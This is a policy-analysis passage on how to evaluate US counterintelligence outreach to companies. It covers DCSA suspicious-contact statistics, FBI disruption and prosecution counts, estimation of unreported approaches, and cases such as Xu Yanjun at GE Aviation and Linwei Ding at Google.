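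The FBI's budget request for 2027 gives an auditor even less to work with. The description of its counterintelligence programme refers to partnerships and information-sharing agreements but gives neither the number of firms briefed nor any results. The bureau asks for 154 more counterintelligence positions, 90 of them for agents, and $73.2 million, and refers readers to a classified addendum for the details. Congress may therefore have better information than the public.

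Secrecy explains some of this, but probably not all. In the same request, the FBI's cyber programme reports notifying at least 80 countries affected by Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign, and the centre that takes tips from the public reports more than two million calls and electronic tips in fiscal year 2025. A list of priority firms would be useful to a foreign intelligence service and should stay secret. The percentage of those firms that the FBI reached would reveal much less, and the bureau could publish it at little risk if the list is long enough that nobody can work out which firms are on it.

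### How capacity has changed since 2025

Coverage also depends on how many people can give briefings, and both NCSC and the FBI appear to have fewer than they did at the start of 2025. The evidence comes mainly from journalists' unnamed sources, and little of it is about outreach specifically.

The clearest change at NCSC is in its leadership, where a reorganisation replaced six senior directors and assistant directors with one acting director, according to *ODNI Planning Job Cuts at Intelligence Coordination Centers* (Collins, 2025). Unnamed sources told the news site Defense One that the centre had already lost staff and would lose more. They also said that only Congress can approve closing NCSC, but that officials could cut it severely without closing it.

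Its parent, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), has shrunk considerably. According to CBS News' *ODNI under Pulte fires 6 staff, sends 45 back to home agencies*, a 2025 plan aimed to cut it from 2,000 people to about 1,300, and the acting director, Bill Pulte, removed another 51 soon after taking over in June 2026. The following month he announced a 30% staff reduction, according to DiMolfetta's *Pulte announces 30% ODNI staff reduction hours before Clayton vote* (2026). He called the latest round of terminations "near final" but did not disclose how many people it affected.

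NCSC's share of these cuts is unclear. Lyn (2026), in *Trump administration conducting mass firings at top US intelligence agency*, relayed a CNN report in which sources expected NCSC and the National Counterterrorism Center to be hit hardest. They were wrong at first about the National Counterterrorism Center, since CBS News found that the June removals had spared the counterterrorism staff. NCSC probably lost some of its outreach staff in cuts on this scale, but nobody has published a figure that would show whether it did.

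The FBI matters more for coverage because it does most of the outreach that companies notice. NPR's *As Trump focuses the FBI on immigration, counterintelligence is falling behind* (2026) reported that counterintelligence squads in many of the 56 field offices had filled only 50% to 60% of their positions, and that several offices had cut the number of squads by half. Its five anonymous sources said managers had moved agents and analysts to violent crime and immigration work. An FBI spokesperson called this false and said the bureau had expanded its counterintelligence task forces to more than 1,500 people.

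Both accounts could be true, because the FBI's figure includes people from partner agencies and from state and local police. Its task forces could have grown while its own squads shrank. The budget does not resolve the dispute. The FBI's funded positions for counterterrorism and counterintelligence combined fell by only about 2% between 2025 and 2026, from 13,252 to 12,996, but a funded position may be vacant, and an agent in a counterintelligence position may spend the week on immigration cases.

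NPR described squads that investigate spies. Other staff do some of the outreach, including the private sector coordinators that each field office had as of 2022, but they depend on investigators for anything specific to tell a firm. If the squad that was tracking a fake consultancy has lost half its agents, the coordinator may have only general advice to pass on.

A field office that loses staff can keep its number of engagements steady by changing what it counts. Suppose four agents used to make 100 visits a year to individual firms, and two of them leave. The remaining two could make 40 visits and give 60 short talks at trade events, and the office would still report 100 engagements. A comparison of outreach before and after 2025 therefore needs the hours agents spent with each priority firm as well as the number of engagements.

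## Reading the number of suspicious contacts that firms report

Once an evaluator knows which firms an agency has briefed, the next step is to examine what firms report. The best public record comes from cleared contractors, because they have to tell DCSA about suspicious contacts. DCSA received nearly 24,000 reports in fiscal year 2021 and more than 32,000 in fiscal year 2024, a rise of about a third. About 13,000 facilities had to report in 2024, for an average of about 2.5 reports each. DCSA judged about 2,700 incidents to be likely foreign attempts, equal to about 8% of that year's reports.

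The data don't justify crediting outreach for the rise in reports or concluding from the yield that contractors mostly waste DCSA's time.

### The trend depends on the starting year

DCSA and its predecessor, the Defense Security Service, have released enough figures to build a longer series, with some gaps. *Defense Contractors Credited for Finding a Russian Export Scheme* (Capaccio, 2016) gives the counts for 2009, 2015 and 2016, and FedScoop's *Trending* gives the count for 2014. One edition of DCSA's annual unclassified report on foreign targeting, *Targeting U.S. Technologies*, gives the 2018 count, and the 2022 edition gives the 2021 count. DCSA's director announced the 2024 count at a conference, according to ALXnow's *Federal security chief warns of rising threats at Alexandria conference* (2025).

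| Fiscal year | Reports received | Facilities | Reports per facility | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 7,002 | – | – | – |
| 2014 | 34,213 | 13,114 | 2.6 | – |
| 2015 | 39,442 | – | – | – |
| 2016 | 45,941 | – | – | 19% |
| 2018 | nearly 50,000 | about 13,000 | 3.8 | 12% |
| 2021 | nearly 24,000 | about 12,550 | 1.9 | – |
| 2024 | more than 32,000 | about 13,000 | 2.5 | 8% |

Reports rose by a third between 2021 and 2024, but they fell by about a third between 2018 and 2024. An official who wanted to show success, or a critic, could therefore choose a starting year that supported their case.

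The 2021 figure is an especially poor baseline because of the pandemic. Travel restrictions kept foreign business visitors away, so contractors had fewer visits to report. DCSA also completed only 49 security reviews that year, compared with 4,692 in 2024, according to GAO. DCSA staff use these reviews partly to check whether a facility reports what it should. Some of the later rise may therefore reflect the return of visitors and inspectors.

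But inspections can't explain the much larger rise before 2018. The agency's reviews fell from 9,222 in 2011 to 6,783 in 2014, according to the 2013 and 2015 editions of the U.S. Department of Defense's *Biennial Report to Congress on Improving Industrial Security*. In 2016 about 60% of facilities had no review, according to GAO's *Protecting Classified Information*. Firms' reports of suspicious contacts kept climbing throughout this period.

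Training seems to fit the earlier growth in reports better, but it doesn't fit the later figures. Industry staff completed 30,200 of the agency's courses in 2011 and 2012 combined, and 75,189 in the following two years, while reports were growing fast. In 2025, contractors completed 338,136 courses, about nine times the annual figure for 2013 and 2014, yet the latest count of reports is slightly below the one for 2014. The comparison is rough because the agency may not have counted the same courses each time. Still, if training caused the earlier growth, there must be some reason why so much more of it has not produced more reports since.

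The agency has interpreted increases in different ways. The number of countries linked to suspicious activity rose from 37 in 1997 to 63 in 2000, which the Defense Security Service (2001) attributed to greater awareness among its own staff and contractors. In its report on 2018, DCSA treated each confirmed report as both a sign of foreign targeting and "a success" for the facility that sent it. A single report can be both, but a rise in the total doesn't show whether foreign targeting or successful reporting has increased.

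In its report on 2021, DCSA wrote that it "cannot estimate in this forum" how much foreign targeting "goes unnoticed or unreported". The phrase "in this forum" leaves open the possibility that the classified companion report includes an estimate, but the report on 2018 called the volume of such incidents simply "unknown".

The average of 2.5 reports per facility is also a poor guide to what a typical facility does. FedScoop reported in 2015 that only 6% of cleared industry provided reports with counterintelligence value. Taken literally, this means fewer than 800 of the 13,114 facilities supplied all the useful reports, but the wording is loose and the 6% might be a share of reports instead. At least a dozen of the largest contractors had set up their own counterintelligence units by then. One such unit could submit hundreds of reports a year, which would raise the national total even if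 nothing changed at the other 13,000 facilities.

### Why a low yield is hard to interpret

The agency adopted a stricter definition of a suspicious report during the eight years in which the table shows yield falling from 19% to 8%, so yield would have fallen even if contractors had sent in exactly the same reports. The Defense Security Service's *Targeting U.S. Technologies* (2017) explains that analysts sorted reports into suspicious, unsubstantiated and of no value. A report counted as suspicious if there was at least an even chance that someone had tried to get protected information or compromise an employee. DCSA used the same threshold for 2018. By 2021 an attempt had to be at least "likely", which is a stricter test.

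Officials also use different terms for the reports that matter, and the yield depends on the term. DCSA's director said that 3,000 to 4,000 of the 32,000 reports in 2024 were "serious", which is 9% to 13%. Another DCSA official, quoted in Air University's *Agency protects DOD classified work from adversaries*, said the agency narrows about 30,000 reports a year to 4,000 or 5,000 "credible" ones, or 13% to 17%. An evaluator who compared a yield from one speech with a yield from another could find a large improvement or decline that never happened.

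The term "suspicious contact report" causes a similar problem. In its report on 2018, DCSA used the term only for the 6,026 incidents that its staff judged to be of concern. In 2025 its director used it for all 32,000 reports. The total number of reports had dropped by a third, but comparing those two figures would suggest a fivefold increase.

Even with a fixed definition, a good briefing could lower the yield. Suppose employees at a group of firms report only the most blatant approaches. They send 100 reports a year, of which 20 involve real attempts. After a briefing, they also report doubtful cases and send 300, of which 36 are real. The yield falls from 20% to 12%, but investigators learn of 16 more attempts. Analysts must also read 184 more false alarms, some of which may cast suspicion on innocent people.

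The agency also keeps unsubstantiated reports, because several together can reveal a pattern. In October 2016, federal agents arrested three people accused of shipping military-grade microchips to Russia through front companies in Brooklyn. The agency's director told Capaccio that five contractor reports had led to the arrests. Companies had noticed something wrong with a customer's inquiries for radiation-hardened chips. One odd inquiry might mean little, but several from the same customer to different firms are more worrying. However, the director had an interest in crediting his programme, and it is unclear from the account whether a briefing had prompted any of the five reports.

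Yield also depends on what kind of contact employees report. In 2021 a third of reported attempts were résumés or applications, many of them from foreign students looking for research positions. These are easy to notice and forward. A skilled recruiter who spends months befriending an engineer leaves much less to report. A briefing about fake consultants should therefore affect reports of paid consulting offers more than the total. DCSA recorded 21% of recent incidents under "exploitation of experts", which includes such offers. It has since launched an awareness campaign, "Your Work is Their Target", that urges contractors to file more reports and update their training on these tactics. If the campaign works as intended, this category should grow faster than others, such as hacking. If every category grows equally, the more likely explanation is a general reminder to report or a general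 increase in spying.

### What GAO's audit adds

GAO's April 2026 audit provides some evidence about whether contractors have the basics in place. In September 2025, DCSA had 1,032 open "vulnerabilities" on its list, meaning weaknesses that broke the security rules and could expose classified information. Of these, 204 concerned training and briefings, and 137 concerned reporting. The reporting group includes failures such as having no internal procedure for telling employees what they must report, or mishandling reports of suspicious contacts.

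These numbers don't show how common such failures are, because they come from a single date and leave out problems that firms had already fixed. They also cover only facilities that DCSA had reviewed, and it completed 4,634 reviews in 2025 while overseeing more than 12,500 facilities. DCSA, or another evaluator with access to the list, could still use it to check whether facilities that fixed a training problem went on to report more approaches, or report them sooner, than similar facilities that had not fixed theirs yet.

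DCSA officials told GAO's auditors that for every year a security review is late, they find 1.5 to 2.5 times more vulnerabilities. GAO mentions an agency chart but does not describe how officials arrived at the figure. The figure seems like evidence that regular contact with firms keeps them secure.

For example, a facility might develop four new weaknesses a year, which nobody fixes until a reviewer points them out. A review after one year would find four, and a review after two years would find eight. This doubling is in the middle of the officials' range, even though the reviewer's visits have no effect on how often the firm makes mistakes. The visits are still worthwhile because weaknesses get fixed sooner. But that benefit comes from inspection and repair, so it is weak evidence about whether a talk about foreign spies helps an engineer recognise one.

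Firms with late reviews may also differ from other firms. DCSA reviews facilities with high-priority technology sooner, so those that wait longest are often the ones it considers less important. Some of them may have a part-time security officer and more problems to begin with.

Older Pentagon data don't fit the officials' claim well either. Between 2011 and 2014, as the number of reviews fell, the average gap between reviews of a facility grew from about 1.4 years to 1.9 years. If each extra year multiplied vulnerabilities by 1.5 to 2.5, the extra half year should have raised the number found per review by roughly 20% to 60%. Instead, the number fell from 1.8 (16,322 ÷ 9,222) to 1.6 (10,856 ÷ 6,783). The claim needs more support than a sentence in an audit, but these data don't disprove it. The agency may have reviewed a different mix of facilities, and it had also started to check that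 firms fixed each weakness, which could have reduced repeat findings.

The pandemic created a fairer test because it delayed reviews almost everywhere, including at firms that DCSA would otherwise have visited on time. DCSA could compare facilities that happened to be due for a review just before the pause with those due just after it, which would remove much of the selection problem. Comparing their suspicious contact reports as well as their vulnerabilities would give better evidence of whether contact makes employees more alert.

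GAO's focus groups with DCSA's regional staff dealt more directly with outreach. In six of the 12 groups, at least one participant said that staying in touch with facilities between formal reviews reduces risk. One said that most of their visits were not reviews, and that staff really managed risk during those other visits. The participants know the firms well, but they were also describing the value of their own work.

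### The campaign around *The Company Man*

Firms without security clearances have no comparable duty to report, so the FBI has to persuade them. Its best-known attempt is a campaign built around *The Company Man*, a 36-minute film that it and NCSC made public in July 2015. The film retells a real case in which two Chinese nationals tried to buy the secret of a Midwestern company's insulation process from one of its employees. The company first called the FBI about trespassers, not realising that they were part of a larger scheme.

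WTOP's *American companies warned of rise in espionage* reports that at the launch, Randall Coleman, the head of the FBI's counterintelligence division, announced a 53% increase in economic espionage cases over the previous year. This number, which people sometimes cite when they discuss the campaign, describes the problem officials wanted to address. It can't be a result of the public launch, which had only just happened.

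It isn't a clean baseline either, because the FBI had started the campaign privately in 2014. The Los Alamos Daily Post's *FBI Launches Nationwide Awareness Campaign On Economic Espionage*, which reprints the bureau's announcement, says agents had already given more than 1,300 briefings with the film in the past year. Coleman gave three reasons for the rise in cases: the FBI had become better at using intelligence to find them, foreign services had become more aggressive, and companies were reporting more. The film may have contributed to the third. If it did, the 53% rise reflects both an early effect of the campaign and the problem the campaign was meant to solve. Nobody can separate the two using the published figures, especially since the number of cases was classified. Officials told The Washington Times (2015) only that it was "in the hundreds".

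William Evanina of NCSC also presented a survey of 165 companies. Of those that responded, 46% said foreign adversaries were their main concern about trade secrets, and 95% named China as the main perpetrator. These answers could have served as a baseline if NCSC had asked the same firms the same questions a year later. But worry is a weak outcome to measure, because a company can be very worried about China and still not know whom to call. It would have been more useful to ask what each firm did the last time an employee received a strange offer.

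The FBI did state a measurable aim, which was to reach smaller companies and trade associations and to encourage firms to come forward if they suspected they were victims. To find out whether this happened, an evaluator would need the dates of the briefings, the names of the firms that attended, and the dates those firms first contacted the bureau. The FBI could compare the firms it briefed in 2014 with those that saw the film only after the public launch. But it chose which firms to brief in 2014, so the two groups might have differed from the start.

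### Why firms stay silent

Officials and lawyers give several reasons why companies don't report. Coleman told The Washington Times that firms worry about their image and their shareholders. Peter Toren, a former federal prosecutor of computer crime and intellectual property cases, said companies had often decided that calling the FBI wasn't worth the trouble and dealt with the matter themselves. In its announcement, the FBI also cited the fear that a trade secret might come out in court.

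These explanations are plausible and suggest different remedies. A briefing about fake recruiters won't reassure a company that fears a public trial, but an explanation of how courts protect trade secrets might. None of these accounts measures how many firms stay silent or which reason matters most.

An anonymous survey of firms could provide both numbers. Its questions would cover whether the firm had noticed an approach or theft in the past year, whom it told, how long it waited and, if it told nobody in government, why not. Repeating the survey after a campaign would show whether more victims were coming forward. The survey would miss incidents that firms had not noticed, so it would not give the full reporting rate. Firms that hide incidents from the government may also ignore the survey, which would make reporting look more common than it is.

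A legal duty to report reduces underreporting but doesn't end it. In both Pentagon reports to Congress, the list of the most common serious vulnerabilities at cleared contractors includes lost or compromised classified information that the contractor had not reported. If some cleared firms don't report losses even when the law requires it, other firms probably fail to report more often.

### Estimating the approaches that nobody reported

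An agency can estimate the number of unreported approaches if it has a second source of information. Say the government learns of 60 approaches to a group of firms from its own sources, such as intercepted messages. The firms report 40 approaches, and 12 are on both lists. The firms therefore reported 12 of the 60 approaches that the government knew about, or 20%. If they report the same share of the approaches it doesn't know about, then their 40 reports are 20% of the total, and the total is 200:

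total = (60 × 40) ÷ 12 = 200

The two lists together contain 88 different approaches (60 + 40 − 12), so both the government and the firms' reports missed about 112. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, mark and release them, and see how many fish in the next catch have marks.

DCSA already has some of what it needs, since it considers intelligence from other agencies alongside contractors' reports. It could do the calculation in secret and publish only the percentage.

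The method assumes that firms are just as likely to report an approach the government knows about as one it doesn't. This often won't be true. If the government learned of six of the 12 shared approaches only because a firm reported them, its independent list has 54 approaches, with an overlap of six. The estimated total then rises to 360 (54 × 40 ÷ 6), and the estimated reporting rate falls from 20% to 11%. An analyst should therefore record how the government first heard of each approach and remove from the government's list those it first heard of from firms.

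A harder problem arises if some approaches are difficult for everyone to detect. Suppose foreign services make 150 clumsy approaches and 600 careful ones. The government detects 45 of the clumsy ones and firms report 40, with 12 on both lists. The government also detects 15 of the careful ones, but firms report none. The counts are still 60, 40 and 12, so the formula still gives 200, although the true total is 750 and firms reported only about 5% of them. Separate estimates for different kinds of approach would help, but no calculation can estimate the number of approaches of a kind that appears on neither list.

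The estimate can also be too high. If the government mostly watches one foreign service and the firms mostly notice another, few contacts will appear on both lists, which inflates the total. Missed matches also inflate it. A recruiter may use one name with the firm and another in an intercepted message, so analysts could miss that the two records describe the same approach. If they miss four of the 12 matches, the estimate rises from 200 to 300. Both lists must also cover the same firms and the same period.

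Chance also matters because 12 is a small number. Even if every assumption holds, 12 out of 60 is consistent with a true reporting rate of about 12% to 32%, and so with a total of roughly 125 to 340.

The method may be more useful for tracking change than for finding the total. If the government's sources and the spies' methods stay much the same, many of the errors will be similar before and after a briefing, so a higher rate afterwards would be informative. But the change would have to be large, or the list long, to be convincing. A rise from 12 of 60 to 21 of 60, for example, would narrowly miss the usual standard of statistical significance.

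### Better measures than volume

Yield is worth tracking if the agency keeps its definition fixed and publishes the number of likely attempts next to the percentage. Otherwise nobody can tell whether a lower yield means fewer real attempts or more false alarms. The agency can also weight reports by seriousness. In 2016 the Defense Security Service rated each one from low to critical. Attempts to buy technology were the fourth most common method, but they ranked first once analysts took the threat into account.

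The delay between an approach and the report matters because a quick report gives agents time to warn other firms. To measure it, an evaluator needs the date of the approach. The 67-day average in GAO's audit is a different delay, the time taken to investigate and close a security violation after someone reports it. A briefing may prompt employees to report messages from a year ago, which is useful but makes the average delay longer. The fairest comparison is between approaches that happened after the briefing and those that happened a similar time before it, with the same number of months allowed for reports to arrive.

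The number of facilities reporting for the first time shows whether outreach has reached beyond the firms that already cooperate. Ten facilities filing their first reports within three months of a briefing are better evidence of this than ten extra reports from a large contractor with its own counterintelligence unit. The number should be given as a share of the facilities that had never reported, since that group shrinks as outreach succeeds. Some facilities may file a trivial report to please an agent, so it helps to check how many first reports describe a likely attempt at spying.

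The most valuable reports tell the government something new. In the example with two lists, 28 of the firms' 40 reports were about approaches the government hadn't known about. An agency could also count the new suspected spies or front companies that reports help to identify, so that fifty firms forwarding the same email would count once. The Defense Security Service used a similar measure, the number of suspected collectors (people or organisations trying to obtain protected information) it identified per member of its counterintelligence staff. It identified 201 collectors in 2010, 657 in 2012 and 989 in 2014. It also estimated that about 1,400 were active each year, which would mean it was finding 70% of them, but the U.S. Department of Defense gives no method for that estimate. The number identified still rises when foreign services send more people, so an agency also needs an estimate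 of the reporting rate to interpret it.

DCSA would find some of these measures hard to calculate today. Officials told GAO that DCSA's main industrial security database cannot show trends over time, and that counterintelligence staff cannot move data from it to classified systems, which is probably where any list of approaches already known to the government would be. DCSA expects to finish a replacement database in fiscal year 2028. Its designers could still add fields for the date of each approach and for whether the government already knew about it.

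## What investigations and prosecutions can and cannot show

A few of firms' reports lead to an arrest, a seizure or a trial. These results depend partly on how many agents and prosecutors are available, whether the suspect is within reach, and what the government is willing to reveal in court, so an evaluator can easily credit or blame outreach for the effects of these other factors.

### What the official counts measure

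In its strategic plan for 2022 to 2026, the Department of Justice set the FBI a target of 400 counterintelligence disruptions or dismantlements a year. It also wanted prosecutors to favourably resolve 90% of cases involving intelligence gathering, export violations or hostile acts against national assets.

The Department of Justice's *FY 2023 Annual Performance Report / FY 2025 Annual Performance Plan* defines a disruption as a direct action that interrupts or inhibits a threat actor. Examples include arrests, asset seizures and steps that impair the actor's ability to operate. A dismantlement leaves an organisation unable to operate or rebuild. Neither requires a prosecution. The department's *FY 2019 Annual Performance Report / FY 2021 Annual Performance Plan* gives the example of companies that the Treasury and Commerce departments put on sanctions lists with the FBI's help.

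The table combines figures from these two reports with 2024 figures from the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation Annual Financial Statements* (2025). It also shows the FBI's terrorism disruptions, including two earlier figures from the news site The Intercept.

| Fiscal year | Counterintelligence disruptions and dismantlements | Terrorism disruptions |
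|---|---|---|
| 2014 | – | 214 |
| 2015 | – | 440 |
| 2018 | 698 | – |
| 2019 | 529 | 518 |
| 2020 | 365 | 561 |
| 2021 | 447 | 793 |
| 2022 | 402 | 438 |
| 2023 | 494 | 405 |
| 2024 | 477 | 496 |

The FBI met its counterintelligence target in each of the plan's first three years, but the target was low. The count had averaged 510 over the previous four years, and the bureau could meet the target even if the count fell a fifth below that average.

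The total doesn't show how many disruptions protected a company. One of the FBI's examples for 2024 is an operation against North Korean computer workers who took remote jobs under false pretences. A warning to employers might have helped with that operation. The department's example for 2023 is the arrest of two men accused of running a secret Chinese police station to intimidate dissidents, which did not involve corporate secrets. The cases also differ greatly in size. The FBI notes that even a complex network case with several arrests and seizures counts as a single dismantlement.

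The FBI writes in an unaudited part of the financial statements that these results "demonstrate effective loss prevention". The results are weak evidence of this because the bureau doesn't estimate what anyone would have lost otherwise. It also acknowledges that meeting its goals depends largely on its resources, so a lower count might only mean that it had fewer agents. Two supervisors who know the case check each claim against written definitions. This should catch careless claims, but outsiders cannot repeat the check because the details are classified.

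The terrorism figures show how hard such a count can be to interpret. Disruptions more than doubled between 2014 and 2015, when the target was only 125. The FBI didn't explain the rise or answer The Intercept's questions about what qualified. Arrests don't account for it, since The Washington Post counted only about 60 terrorism-related arrests in 2015. Michael German, a former agent, worried that a numerical target encouraged the bureau to pursue cases where there was no real threat. David Gomez, another former agent, thought the FBI had begun to disrupt suspects early instead of watching them for a long time. The published number doesn't show whether the bureau was counting more cases that posed no real threat, as German feared, or had changed its tactics, as Gomez thought.

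The department had also reported inflated figures before. Its inspector general found in 2007 that the FBI had included marriage fraud and immigration cases in its terrorism records, and in 2013 that the office overseeing US attorneys had significantly overstated terrorism convictions.

A count would be more useful if it separated out the results that outreach can influence. The FBI's cyber division came close in 2019, when it recorded a "deterrence" if defensive measures stopped an attacker, including measures a partner had adopted because of the FBI's engagement. However, the published total of 15,897 combined deterrences with detections, disruptions and dismantlements. If the counterintelligence division kept a separate count of cases in which a firm's new precautions stopped an attempt, an evaluator could check a sample of them with the firms.

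### Why conviction rates are so high

Prosecutors favourably resolved 98% of the cases in the department's counterintelligence measure in 2022 and 96% in 2023. Under an earlier measure that covered only espionage defendants, the rate was 99% of 74 people in 2019. These rates suggest that prosecutors usually bring cases they can win. They do not cover thefts that nobody discovered or suspects whom prosecutors decided not to charge.

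The rate also depends on how the department counts cases that the government abandons. In its 2019 measure for cyber defendants, the department left out cases dismissed with the government's support. In its later measure for pandemic fraud, it counted such dismissals as favourable. Its definition for counterintelligence cases mentions guilty pleas and convictions but not how it treats dismissals.

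If 100 people face charges, courts might convict 80 and acquit 5, while the government drops the other 15 cases. The success rate is 80% if the government counts the dropped cases as failures, 94% if it leaves them out (80 ÷ 85), and 95% if it counts them as favourable outcomes. Some of those 15 people may have lost their jobs over charges that the government could not prove. An evaluator should therefore ask how many people were charged and what happened to each of them.

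### Five questions to ask about each case

Individual cases can provide better evidence about outreach than totals can. An evaluator can ask the same five questions about each one:

- Had an agency briefed the firm before the approach or theft began, and if so, whom did it brief?
- Who first noticed that something was wrong?
- How much time passed between the first suspicious act and the FBI learning of it?
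- What had already left the firm by then?
- Did the firm's help change the result?

Two people should code each case separately and then compare their answers. They need to distinguish "no" from "unknown", especially on the first question. Prosecutors can convict a thief without proving that anyone had briefed the victim, so court documents may not mention a briefing even if there were several. The FBI's log of engagements and an interview with the firm's security staff are better sources.

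The most persuasive case would be one where an employee attended a briefing, recognised an approach because of it, and reported it before anything left the firm. Even with several such cases, an evaluator would need to compare briefed firms with similar unbriefed ones. If 40% of all these firms had a briefing, and briefed firms also accounted for 40% of the cases caught early, the briefings probably made little difference to early detection.

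### Xu Yanjun and GE Aviation

Xu Yanjun was an officer in China's Ministry of State Security who wanted GE Aviation's technology for composite fan modules, the light but strong front section of a jet engine. In 2017 a GE engineer accepted an invitation to give a talk at a university in Nanjing, where he met Xu, who was using a false name. Press accounts indicate that the FBI contacted GE after learning about the trip, rather than GE first reporting it to the FBI.

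GE agreed to help. The engineer kept writing to Xu and, with the company's cooperation, sent him a two-page document. Xu then asked for a list of the files on the engineer's work computer and arranged to meet him in Europe. Belgian authorities arrested Xu in April 2018 and later extradited him to the United States. A jury in Cincinnati convicted him in November 2021, and a judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison a year later. He went home in a prisoner exchange in November 2024.

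GE's help clearly changed the result. Xu worked in China, where American police could not arrest him, and he travelled to Belgium only because he thought the engineer would bring him something valuable. The case is therefore strong evidence that a company's cooperation can lead to an arrest. It does little to show that briefings teach employees to recognise approaches, because the engineer had accepted the invitation and the FBI apparently found out by other means. An evaluator could ask GE's security staff whether earlier contact with the bureau made the company quicker to cooperate.

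### Linwei Ding and Google

Linwei Ding, a software engineer, copied confidential files about the chips and software Google uses to train large AI models. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, he uploaded them to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. Prosecutors first put the number of files at more than 500 and later at more than 1,000.

Google discovered the copying before the FBI did, but about 19 months after the first upload. According to the March 2024 indictment, the company detected a separate upload in early December 2023, which Ding said was a record of his own work. At the end of that month, Google learned that he had presented himself at a conference in Beijing as the head of a Chinese AI company. It then searched his network history and found the older uploads. FBI agents searched his home about a week later. Better relations between Google and the FBI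 could have saved very little time after the discovery, but earlier detection could have prevented most of the loss.

It is also unclear whether a talk about fake recruiters would have helped. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that a Chinese startup offered Ding a job as chief technology officer several months after he started moving the files. On that account, the offer didn't prompt the theft. Stricter limits on copying or a more suspicious colleague might have mattered more. Prosecutors said an intern used Ding's identification card several times while Ding was in China, to make it look as if he was in the office. A briefing that led the intern to refuse or report the request might have exposed Ding sooner.

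In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Roman Rozhavsky of the FBI called it the "first-ever conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges", according to The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026). In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out all seven espionage convictions. He ruled that no rational jury could have found, beyond a reasonable doubt, that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government when he was taking the files. The Department of Justice had pointed to his application to a Chinese talent programme, in which he said he would help China build world-class computing infrastructure, but he applied in late 2023, after the uploads.

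The trade secret convictions stand, although Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. On September 1 Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than 12 months in prison. He must also pay a $25,000 fine and more than $189,000 in restitution, according to Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*. Hess (2026) reported in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* that the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him in October.

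An evaluator who coded the case in January would have recorded a successful economic espionage prosecution, and that entry would now be wrong. Each entry therefore needs a date, and someone should check it again after any appeal. Because the FBI can count non-judicial actions as disruptions, the sanctions could also make one theft appear in its statistics more than once, the second time years after the files were copied.

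### Two cases with less detail

The Department of Justice National Security Division's *FY 2027 Performance Budget Congressional Submission* summarises two other recent cases. The Pentagon's research agency funded a project at Corning to develop optical fibres for high-powered lasers. Ji Wang, who worked on the project, stole data from it and tried to start a business in China with a grant from a government talent programme. A jury convicted him of economic espionage and trade secret theft in November 2025.

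Peter Williams was the general manager of a cleared contractor that sold hacking tools only to the US government and selected allies. He stole at least eight components of these tools and sold them to a Russian broker who had promised him millions of dollars in cryptocurrency. He pleaded guilty in October 2025. Because of his position, an employee who noticed something odd might have had to report it to people who worked for him. A way to report directly to the government might solve that problem, but training about outside approaches would not.

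| Case | Who noticed first | Time before the FBI knew | What had left the firm | Effect of the firm's help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and GE Aviation | Apparently the FBI | Some months after the talk | The contents of one talk | Brought Xu to Belgium, where police arrested him |
| Ding and Google | Google | About 19 months after the first upload | More than 1,000 files, according to prosecutors | Exposed the uploads, but too late to prevent them |
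| Wang and Corning | Not stated | Not stated | Data on laser fibres | Not stated |
| Williams and his employer | Not stated | Not stated | At least eight components of hacking tools | Not stated |

"Not stated" means that the division's short summary of the case doesn't give the answer. These summaries don't mention earlier briefings either. Trial records or the firms might have the missing answers. The table leaves out the first question because the FBI's log is the best source for it in all four cases, and without that log none of the cases can be credited to a briefing. In the two cases with more detail, the discovery did not come from an employee recognising and reporting an approach.

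### Why more cases can mean success or failure

A theft reaches court only if someone discovers it, investigators identify a suspect, and prosecutors can charge that person without exposing too many secrets. Prosecuted cases therefore probably overrepresent careless thieves and people who live in the United States. They also leave out some of the best results of outreach, such as an employee deleting a fake recruiter's message.

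The number of cases can therefore rise or fall after a successful briefing. For example, two groups of firms might each face 100 attempted thefts. Unbriefed employees stop 20, and 8 of the 80 thefts that succeed lead to prosecutions. Briefed employees stop 60, so the briefing prevents 40 thefts and another 40 still succeed. If the briefed firms also keep better records and call the FBI sooner, 12 of those 40 might lead to prosecutions. If only a tenth do, as at the unbriefed firms, there are 4 prosecutions.

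The count can also rise because foreign services steal more, which was one possible explanation for the increase in cases that the FBI announced in 2015. Staffing affects the count too. The National Security Division's counterintelligence and export control section reported 114 charged cases in 2019, 163 in 2023 and 139 in 2024. It reported 67 for 2025, but that figure covers only the cases that the section handled as a partner, which it had not counted separately before. The section also shrank from 45 criminal prosecutors in mid-2024 to 27, while its total workload stayed at about 1,500 matters. The drop in cases could reflect the new definition, the loss of prosecutors or fewer crimes. Either the case figures or the defendant figures are probably wrong as well, because the division gives identical numbers for both in all four years, although a single case can have several defendants.

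A law from December 2025, reproduced on congress.wiki, may help evaluators a little. It requires the FBI to tell Congress each year how many counterintelligence cases are active and how many it opened, with separate figures for Russia, China and other countries. The report must be unclassified but can have a classified annex. The law doesn't require the FBI to say how many cases began with a company's report or how many it closed without finding wrongdoing, although those figures would be much more useful for evaluating outreach.

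### The cost of suspecting the wrong people

Investigations can also harm innocent people. Some of the clearest examples come from the China Initiative, a programme of prosecutions and outreach that the Justice Department launched in November 2018. The department's performance report for 2019 describes an effort to identify priority cases of Chinese economic espionage and conclude them quickly. The initiative also prioritised outreach to the public about intellectual property theft.

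Several cases against scientists of Chinese origin collapsed, including one from before the initiative. In May 2015 FBI agents arrested Xiaoxing Xi, a physicist at Temple University, on charges related to sharing a protected design with colleagues in China. Prosecutors dropped the case four months later, after experts explained that the drawings showed a different device. Prosecutors charged Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, with hiding his ties to a Chinese university while he worked on research for NASA. The jury could not agree on a verdict, and a judge acquitted him in September 2021. In January 2022 prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology whom they had accused of not disclosing links to China in a grant application. They said they could no longer prove the charges.

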